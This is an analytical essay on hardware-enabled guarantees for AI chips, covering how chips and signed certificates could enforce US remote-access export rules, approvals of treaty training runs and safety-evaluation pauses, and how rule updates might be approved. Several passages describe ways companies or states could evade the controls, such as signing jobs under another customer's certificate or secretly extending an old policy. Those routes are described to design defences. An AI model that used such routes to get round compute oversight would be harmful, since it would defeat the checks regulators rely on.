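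The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that provides Chinese customers with 500 H100s at each of two linked sites exceeds the threshold, because the 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP. The chips could measure traffic between the sites, but that wouldn't show whether the operator runs the sites as a unified whole. An auditor could examine the network and certify which sites are linked.

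Customers can also combine sites run by different operators. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s from each of four unrelated operators would have about 48 million TPP, although each operator would be below the threshold. Lawyers could argue over whether training one model across all four sites would link them. No operator could detect the combination from its own chips, but a certifying body that received all four applications could add up the TPP.

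A chip performs the same operations whoever owns the company using it, so it cannot detect ownership. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how TikTok's Chinese parent company used chips in Norway. The British company Nscale supplied them to Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. The B200 is newer and faster than the H100, and even 2,000 H100s would be far over the new threshold.

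Data centers and chip exporters must now investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A certifying body could do this instead and sign its findings. It would have to trace each subsidiary to its ultimate parent. It would also have to repeat the check from time to time, because a company can change owners without changing its software.

Indirect access is harder to certify. The rule covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company through another customer, such as one that rents chips and sublets them. A certificate could correctly describe the company that signed the contract but omit the one using the chips.

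A certificate could list the checks an exporter made, but neither a certificate nor a chip can establish what the exporter knew. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately ignores warning signs. This knowledge determines whether the exporter broke the law, but the chip only has to check whether covered customers are using too much capacity. The chip's rule would be stricter than the law, because it could stop work at a data center even if a customer had deceived everyone involved in the sale.

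Finally, the rule covers later changes of use. If a data center starts serving covered customers above the threshold, it may need a license even if its owner had no part in the original export. A chip could detect a job from a new customer, but it could not detect that a Chinese company had bought an existing customer. An expiry date on the certificate would force someone to check again.

| Clause | Can the chip observe it? | Can a certificate supply it? |
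|---|---|---|
| More than 12 million TPP | Yes, if the chips share records | Yes, as a share for each customer |
| Linked data centers | Only the traffic between them | Yes, after an audit |
| Headquarters and ultimate parent | No | Yes, if the certifier investigates |
| Indirect access | No | Partly, since customers can hide subletting |
| The exporter's knowledge | No | No, only a record of the exporter's checks |
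| Later changes of use | Only some changes | Yes, until the next change |

### Reactions to the rule

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written its text. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an early reaction from a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This also matters for certificates, because the agency whose key signs a decision may not be the one that made it.

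Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on the rule, expects it to have major implications for many industries. The firm sees the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise before public comments close on January 19, 2027. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest, so the definition of "linked" could affect how companies build their networks. The firm considers some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal to be contestable.

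Singapore's government is consulting companies about the rule's effect on their business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Its ministries also said that they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. Singapore has a particular interest in the rule because it separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, wherever their users are based. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. To apply this exemption, a region lock would need a certificate of ownership as well as the chip's location, because two neighboring data centers in Singapore could be subject to different rules.

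### Approvals, evaluations and military use

The MIRI draft requires approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips' shared log can show that a run has reached 10²² FLOP, but officials have to decide whether the developer's plans are acceptable. If they sign an approval, A, the chip's part is short:

```
if sum(log) > BAN_LEVEL:
    stop()
if sum(log) > APPROVAL_LEVEL
   and not (signature_valid(A, AUTHORITY_KEY)
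            and A.run == this_run
            and sum(log) <= A.limit):
    stop()
```

A thousand H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10²² FLOP in seven hours, so in practice the developer would need the approval before starting.

Officials would have to decide how an approval identifies a run. If the approval contains the fingerprint of an exact program, the developer needs a new approval to fix a bug. If it lists only the developer, the chips and a FLOP limit, the developer could describe one experiment and carry out another. Officials might compromise by approving a broad plan with a low FLOP limit and requiring the exact program for anything larger.

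A treaty might also allow training to continue only if the partly trained model passes a safety evaluation. At set intervals, the chips would save a copy of the model and record its hash. An evaluator would test the copy and sign the hash together with the result. The chips would then compare the signed hash with their own record, so a developer could not submit a harmless model for testing while training a different one.

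The interval between evaluations matters a great deal. Suppose training must pause for a 14-day evaluation after every 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s at 40% utilization would run for about three days and then sit idle for two weeks, or 83% of the time. If the treaty allowed training to continue during the evaluation, the chips would perform another 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP before the result arrived, nearly half the draft's cap for an entire run. A failed test would stop further training, but the developer might already have a more capable version of the model that failed.

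A ban on military use is harder to certify than an approval or a statement about ownership. An authority's signature is enough to make a run permissible, and investigators can check a statement about ownership against company records. A promise not to use a model for military purposes concerns the future, so it could be sincere when an inspector certifies it and broken a week later. A model that plans delivery routes for supermarkets could also plan them for an army, and the customer could copy the routes to a computer that no inspector sees.

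An inspector could instead certify that a customer has no military contracts or that a data center is not on a military base. The chip could check either certificate, though neither would rule out military use. Aarne and Petrie also consider verification in sensitive facilities and in cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). Armed forces may well refuse inspectors the access this would require.

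Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to evade flexHEG's rules and probably report them to an international body, as they do for nuclear weapons technology. For a ban on military use, such reports could be more informative than anything a chip can measure.

### A certificate and a request

Export officials already use signed statements on paper. One BIS form, from a program the agency has since abolished, had an authorized person sign to certify that the buyer had not received chips totaling 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) that calendar year. The buyer was vouching for itself, whereas a chip should accept statements about ownership only from a body that has checked them independently.

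For the remote-access rule, such a body could issue a certificate with these fields:

| Field | Example | What the chip checks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer key | The customer's public key | That the customer signed the job |
| Customer class | Covered | That the policy allows this class |
| Capacity share | 7,920,000 TPP | That the customer's chips stay within it |
| Site | Data center 12 | That it matches the last confirmed location |
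| Expiry | 90 days after issue | That the date has not passed |

The certifier signs all five fields together. The chip's policy is then:

```
on start_job(job, C):
    if signature_valid(C, CERTIFIER_KEY)
       and signature_valid(job, C.customer_key)
       and C.class in ALLOWED_CLASSES
       and C.site == last_confirmed_site
       and clock < C.expiry
       and tpp_in_use(C.customer_key) + MY_TPP <= C.share:
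        start()
    else:
        refuse()
```

Suppose a video game studio in Singapore wants to rent 500 H100s from a data center in Finland that already provides 200 to another covered customer. The certifier counts the two customers' chips together, which is the stricter reading of the threshold.

1. The operator sends the studio's application to the certifier.
2. The certifier searches company registers and finds that the studio's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. It therefore puts the studio in the covered class.
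3. It adds up the capacity for covered customers at the data center and any others linked to it. The total is 700 H100s, or 11,088,000 TPP, so the operator does not need an export license.
4. It signs a certificate for 500 H100s, or 7,920,000 TPP, and the operator loads this onto the chips.
5. The studio signs a job with its private key. Five hundred chips check the certificate and start work. A 501st refuses, because it would take the studio over its share.
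6. A month later, the studio asks for another 100 chips. The new total would be 12,672,000 TPP, so the certifier refuses unless the operator obtains an export license.

Most of this policy is a table rule, but the capacity share requires a shared count. The certifier could avoid the count by listing 500 particular chips. Each chip would then only have to check that its ID is on the list, but the operator would need a new certificate whenever it replaced a listed chip.

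The most promising way to cheat is to use a certificate from the wrong class. A European company could get a certificate as an uncovered customer, then sign the studio's jobs with its own key, and every check on the chip would succeed. The certifier might discover this from payments or an audit, but a more powerful guarantee processor would not help.

### Moving the general computation

The code in this example would stay the same if the government added a country to its list or changed its definition of an ultimate parent. The certifier would change its procedures and use them for new certificates. People and ordinary computers outside the chip would still have to trace owners, read training plans and test models. The rule needs as much judgement as before, but the chip no longer needs general computation to apply it.

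A manufacturer could make fixed logic more flexible with a generic certificate stating that the holder meets, for example, condition 12 until a certain date. Regulators could decide years later what condition 12 means. The fixed logic could then enforce almost any judgement for which there is time to get a signed certificate, including one based on safety tests that don't exist yet.

Other parts of the policy have to stay on the chip. A certifier can't observe how many operations a chip performed in the last second or whether the weights changed after an inspection, so certificates can't replace trusted measurements. Certificates also can't provide judgements that the chip needs immediately, such as whether to release each answer a model produces.

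Moving the judgement off the chip would help security, because rival governments would have less on-chip code to inspect. The certifier could also fix mistakes in its procedures without updating every device. But it would become an attractive target. Anyone who stole its private key could approve any customer, whereas an attacker who broke into one guarantee processor might gain only one chip.

### Discretion and abuse

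A generic condition could also enforce rules that nobody agreed to. The chip cannot determine whether the certifier rejected a company because of its owners or because it competes with a politically favored company. An operating license gives its issuer similar power over a chip's owner. Customer certificates would also let the signer block a single tenant while the rest of the data center kept working, so fewer people would notice.

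Certifiers could limit this by signing facts instead of permissions. If a certificate contains the country where the customer's parent company is headquartered, and a published policy determines the result, the customer can use company records to challenge the fact. A certificate that contains only "approved" or "refused" gives the customer much less to challenge. This protection works better for ownership rules than for approvals of training plans, because someone still has to judge the plan.

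Dividing the power to certify among several bodies involves the same trade-off as it does for operating licenses. If a certificate from any one body is enough, customers with something to hide will apply to the least careful one.

Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consensus or a supermajority among a group of approvers for flexHEG's own rules, to protect against abuse. They also propose a baseline set of rules to serve as both a fallback and a bill of rights. They would guarantee a minimum use to unlicensed chips, and a baseline for customers might similarly give everyone 16 H100s without a certificate, about 2% of the remote-access threshold. However, 48 fake customers could together exceed the threshold, so the chips would need to limit the total capacity that all uncertified customers could use at a site.

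The policy must also specify what happens when an application receives no answer. If the chip treats silence as refusal, a backlog blocks honest customers. If it treats silence as approval after 30 days, the certifier must act to exclude anyone, and a covered customer can be approved whenever the certifier is overloaded. Automatic approval might be acceptable for a game studio, but refusal seems the safer default for a training run near the treaty's upper limit.

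### Connections and customer lists

An operator can deliver certificates to disconnected chips on a physical drive, as with operating licenses. But a disconnected chip cannot detect that the certifier has withdrawn a certificate. If a Chinese company buys the customer on a random day during a 90-day certificate, the chips will use the old class for an average of 45 more days. Daily certificates would cut this to half a day, but any network failure lasting more than a day would stop every customer's work. A regulator could require frequent renewal only for customers with large shares, where an outdated class would do the most harm.

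Certificates also require operators to tell the certifier who rents their chips, how many and where. Operators may regard this information as a trade secret. The approval program that BIS created for foreign data centers in 2024 could similarly require detailed information about their customers during its review, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

The chips do not need customers' names. A certificate could contain a random-looking public key, a class and a share, so copying it from a server would not reveal the customer's identity. The certifier would still need to know who the customer was. Private auditing firms could issue the certificates and keep the full customer lists from governments, but the operators would probably choose and pay the firms, which would give the auditors a reason not to check carefully.

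## How the rules change after chips are deployed

When a customer changes owners, a certifier can issue a new certificate without changing the policy on the chips. But governments also change the rules themselves, and Petrie and colleagues want general-purpose logic largely because nobody can foresee those changes. US chip controls can be used to test that argument, because officials have rewritten them several times since October 2022.

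### Changes to US chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) initially required a license to ship a chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to be at least 4,800. The chip's figures came from the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

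A manufacturer could avoid this rule by slowing a chip's links. A chip with a speed score of 5,000 and links of 400 GB/s was below the link threshold but could still be very useful for training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link threshold and kept 4,800 as a limit on TPP, the new name for the speed score. It also added performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the changes were meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip.

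Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each, for example, match one with a TPP of 4,800. If each small chip has an area of 250 mm², its density is 1,600 / 250 = 6.4, which is above the limit of 5.92, so the strictest controls apply. At 400 mm² the density is 4, and a looser set of controls applies. At 600 mm² the density is 2.7, and neither set applies.

The 2023 rule also covered more countries, as well as customers anywhere whose ultimate parent company was in certain countries. It exempted slower chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centers, so two physically identical chips could have a different legal status if their makers marketed them differently.

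In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory sold separately from AI chips to its export controls, measuring it by bandwidth per square millimeter. The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. It would have required licenses worldwide and given many countries an allocation of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) each through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. It also set security conditions for approved data centers. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues sketched a path to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) in which these conditions helped create demand for secure hardware. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced, and it completed the repeal in November 2026.

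The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy H200-class chips in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The resulting rule lets officials consider each application on its merits. Besides meeting the conditions on TPP, sales and customer screening, chips must have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to the Federal Register. The November 2026 rule tightened controls on remote access and five countries.

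The main changes after October 2022 fall into four types. This list leaves out controls on model weights and manufacturing equipment, and procedures such as notice periods.

| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | No minimum link speed | Number |
| October 2023 | Lower TPP thresholds for dense chips | Number |
| October 2023 | Performance density | Measured quantity |
| October 2023 | More countries | List entry |
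| October 2023 | Location of the customer's ultimate parent | Judgement |
| October 2023 | Exemption based on design and marketing | Judgement |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth density of separate memory | Measured quantity |
| January 2025 | License requirement for the rest of the world | List entry |
| January 2025 | Total TPP shipped to each country | Measured quantity |
| January 2025 | Security of approved data centers | Judgement |
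| May 2025 | Repeal of the worldwide requirement announced | List entry |
| January 2026 | TPP ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review | Number |
| January 2026 | Total memory bandwidth | Measured quantity |
| January 2026 | Sales to China relative to US sales | Measured quantity |
| January 2026 | Screening of customers and remote users | Judgement |
| November 2026 | Five more countries | List entry |
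| November 2026 | Computing power supplied remotely | Measured quantity |
| November 2026 | Exception for recommender systems | Judgement |

Of the 18 changes, three are new numbers, four are changes to lists, six are new measured quantities and five are new kinds of judgement. Fixed logic designed around the 2022 rule could have handled only the new numbers and the list changes, and only if the manufacturer had left room for extra rows in the policy's table. The other 11 changes needed terms that this logic would not have included.

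The totals depend on how the rules are divided. For instance, Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that H200s shipped to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so the shipping route could count as another new fact. But small differences in the count are unlikely to change the finding that the original vocabulary was much too small.

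### What officials foresaw

Officials had anticipated some of these changes. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for public comments on customers who use cloud services to develop large AI models. It listed the number of weights in a model, its training compute and the size of its training data as possible thresholds. When the bureau restricted remote access in 2026, it instead based the threshold on the computing power that a data center supplies. A chip designer who had reserved only the quantities mentioned in 2023 would have lacked the one that the 2026 rule uses.

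BIS also asked whether it could exempt chips with built-in limits on networking. In its example, a set of up to 256 accelerators could communicate with anything outside the set at no more than 1 GB/s. The same document had removed link speed from the export thresholds. A designer who therefore left link speed out of a chip's vocabulary would have made this exemption impossible to enforce.

### Rules that need no policy on the chip

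Most of these changes place few requirements on what a chip does after delivery. Seven classify a product by its specifications or marketing, and six concern destinations or sales totals. Officials can apply all 13 before a chip leaves the seller. A location lock could help enforce the destination rules afterwards, but those rules don't require one.

The remaining five concern the customer's parent company, data center security, customer screening, remote computing power and recommender systems. These can change while a chip is in use, so an on-chip policy would be more useful for them, but most of the work is still investigating people and companies.

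The record is therefore better evidence about how governments change their minds than about what chips need to compute. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the January 2026 terms, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls should "evolve with changes in technology". Treaty rules would probably have to change with technology too, because MIRI's draft treaty needed a new quantity, accelerator memory, within five months of publication.

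### Hardware lead times

Export officials can use a new measurement as soon as a rule takes effect, but a chip can use it only if its hardware supports it. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in mechanisms, including one to four years for manufacturers to add them to all leading chip designs. The remaining 2.7 to 3.9 years is the time for the older generation of chips to stop being useful for frontier development, based on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI.

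The first part is a rough guess, because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. The second part assumes the stock of computing power keeps growing at the pace Epoch observed. If growth slows, older chips will make up a significant share of the total for longer.

If a manufacturer had started work in October 2022 with the vocabulary of that month's rule, its chips would displace older ones in June 2026 on the fastest estimate and in September 2030 on the slowest. By June 2026, BIS had made or announced 15 of the 18 changes. A manufacturer starting in December 2026 would reach the same stage between August 2030 and late 2034, and its chips would remain in use after that.

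Signed updates can shorten this delay for numbers, lists and code, but they can't add a sensor.

### Approving an update

Whoever approves updates has great power, because an update can change the rules on every chip. In Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, the manufacturer loads each guarantee processor with the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs. The chip installs a new policy only if all the approvers have signed it.

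Requiring unanimous approval makes the rules hard to abuse but also hard to tighten, because the approver most tolerant of risk can block any new restriction. Adding approvers makes both harder and slows negotiations. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver, which would give them a stake without giving each one a veto.

The main alternative is to require k of n votes for an update. If seven of ten votes are required, any four can block an update. A state with only three votes could be outvoted, and the others might slow down a type of chip that it mainly uses or pressure it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on having enough votes to block updates, which would give them the same veto that an approver has.

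Updates would also expire. If they didn't, a state could put off installing a stricter policy until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to break the new rule. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of an update's lifetime, though the first versions might last only one month so that repairs reach every device quickly.

Rules that expired after three months would have needed about 16 renewals between October 2022 and November 2026. US controls changed in far fewer batches, so most renewals would have involved only repairs or signing the same rules again. Each renewal would still have given an approver a chance to demand something in return.

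### Expiry without agreement

If every chip locks when its policy expires and negotiations over a new one fail, any approver can threaten the others by withholding its signature. The danger is greatest if one state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing policy. But this creates another way to cheat, because after all the approvers sign a stricter policy, some of them might secretly extend the old one for certain data centers. Chips with the extension could not detect that a newer policy exists.

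Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also gives more leverage to approvers who withhold theirs. With three approvers and a majority rule, two can already block an extension and make demands of the third. States could also require chips to attest to their policy version, though a state could claim that the missing chips were lost in transit. A third option is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every update and does not sign conflicting ones, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

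Expiry would be less drastic if chips reverted to a restrictive baseline ruleset instead of locking. Owners could then keep running small clusters and approved workloads while governments negotiated, and extensions might be unnecessary.

However, a baseline protects owners only if the authorities can't easily remove it, which also makes it hard to repair. Petrie and colleagues warn that a bug or loophole in it might be impossible to fix reliably. Aarne and Petrie consider baselines very challenging for early versions of the hardware. They also expect major states to reject an arrangement that could exclude them from frontier research indefinitely.

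### One-way ratchets

The approvers could also restrict what future policies may contain, for example with a ratchet that lets rules change in only one direction. The simplest ratchet makes all updates optional, so owners install only policies that give them more freedom.

This could suit governments that agree on strict rules after a serious AI accident but are unsure how dangerous the technology is. They might ban all workloads above a moderate FLOP threshold and gradually add exceptions for those they judged safe. Chip owners would not have to worry that a later update would add surveillance. But they could refuse updates that fix security flaws, and better algorithms might make workloads below the threshold dangerous.

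A ratchet would have suited US controls poorly, because one in either direction would have blocked some of the changes officials made. They tightened the controls in 2023, 2024 and January 2025, loosened them in May 2025 and January 2026, and mostly tightened them again in November 2026.

### Parameters, code and vetoes

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different types of update could need different approvers. One natural arrangement is to make small adjustments easy and new code hard. With five approvers, the logic might be:

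```
on new_update(U):
    if U.version <= current_version:
        reject()
    if U.contains_code or not within_ranges(U.parameters):
        needed = 5
    else:
        needed = 3
    if valid_signatures(U) >= needed:
        install(U)
```

Three of the five approvers could change a parameter within its agreed range. A change outside that range, or any new code, would need all five. This makes sense to an engineer, since a person can check a number much more easily than they can check a program.

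The agreed range for a cap also affects who can veto a change. Suppose the cap on training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, and three approvers can move it anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵. They could cut the cap tenfold over the objections of the state with the largest AI industry. That state could not block the cut even if it ended most of its training runs, though it could veto a harmless correction to the code. It would therefore negotiate hard over the range before joining. A narrower range would protect it better but leave the other states less room to respond to new risks.

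Other parameters could be just as contentious. A speed limit of zero turns off every chip, and deleting one country's landmarks from a location policy could shut down that country's data centers. If the policy is a table, adding a row changes only data but can create a new rule. The approvers would have to decide in advance whether adding a row counts as changing a parameter.

Whoever defines a generic condition in a certificate can also tighten a rule without any update, so states that want a veto over new rules would also need one over these definitions. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program could robustly enforce a general ban on rules that favor or disadvantage particular states, because it is hard to define precisely what counts as such a rule.

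US export law already makes some changes easier than others. Adding a country to the November 2026 rule's list of five has large consequences for that country but requires little procedure. The Secretary of Commerce can do it after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

### General logic or spare quantities

The record is a good argument for general-purpose logic. In just over four years, 11 of the 18 changes went beyond the original vocabulary, and one of the first two thresholds lasted only a year. A program could also combine raw observations in ways the designers had not defined. For example, it might compare arithmetic with memory traffic to look for a newly restricted type of workload. A fixed table could do this only if someone had included the comparison in advance.

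Supporters can also point out that the guarantee processor will need code updates anyway, to fix bugs and security flaws. The hardware would therefore still accept updates even if they were never used to add new rules, and an attacker who could forge one would be dangerous either way.

The argument for fixed logic is that none of the 18 changes required the chip to run a new kind of program. The new quantities were product specifications, sales totals or sums of computing power, and officials could supply the new judgements as certificates. A manufacturer could therefore reserve blank fields in the policy's table for terms added later. When BIS introduced performance density, for instance, it could have signed a list of each chip model's density. The chip would not have needed to measure its own area, and nobody would have had to predict in 2022 that the rules would use performance density.

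Fixed logic would also make updates easier to trust, because rival governments could inspect the code once and then review only the data in each update. The manufacturer would still need to include spare measurements, such as memory use and several kinds of traffic, so that later rules could cover what a chip does while running. Each measurement would add some cost and another input to protect.

If chips had needed to apply all 18 changes, the four main designs would have compared as follows:

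| Design | Changes absorbed |
|---|---|
| Fixed logic with only the 2022 quantities | 7 |
| General programs without outside certificates | 9 |
| Fixed logic with blank fields, shared counts and certificates | 17 |
| General programs with certificates | 17 |

For general programs without certificates, an update could add only each chip model's performance density and total memory bandwidth. The programs would still lack the facts about customers and sales. No design covers the control on separate memory, because that control applies before anyone builds the memory into an AI chip.

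By this count, outside information matters much more than programmability. But the comparison favors fixed logic, because officials wrote these rules for exporters with data sheets and customer records. A treaty that governs training might change in other ways, for example by requiring a new test of each model's behavior while the chips are running. The US record doesn't show how often that would happen, but it does show that a manufacturer should expect new inputs with either kind of logic.
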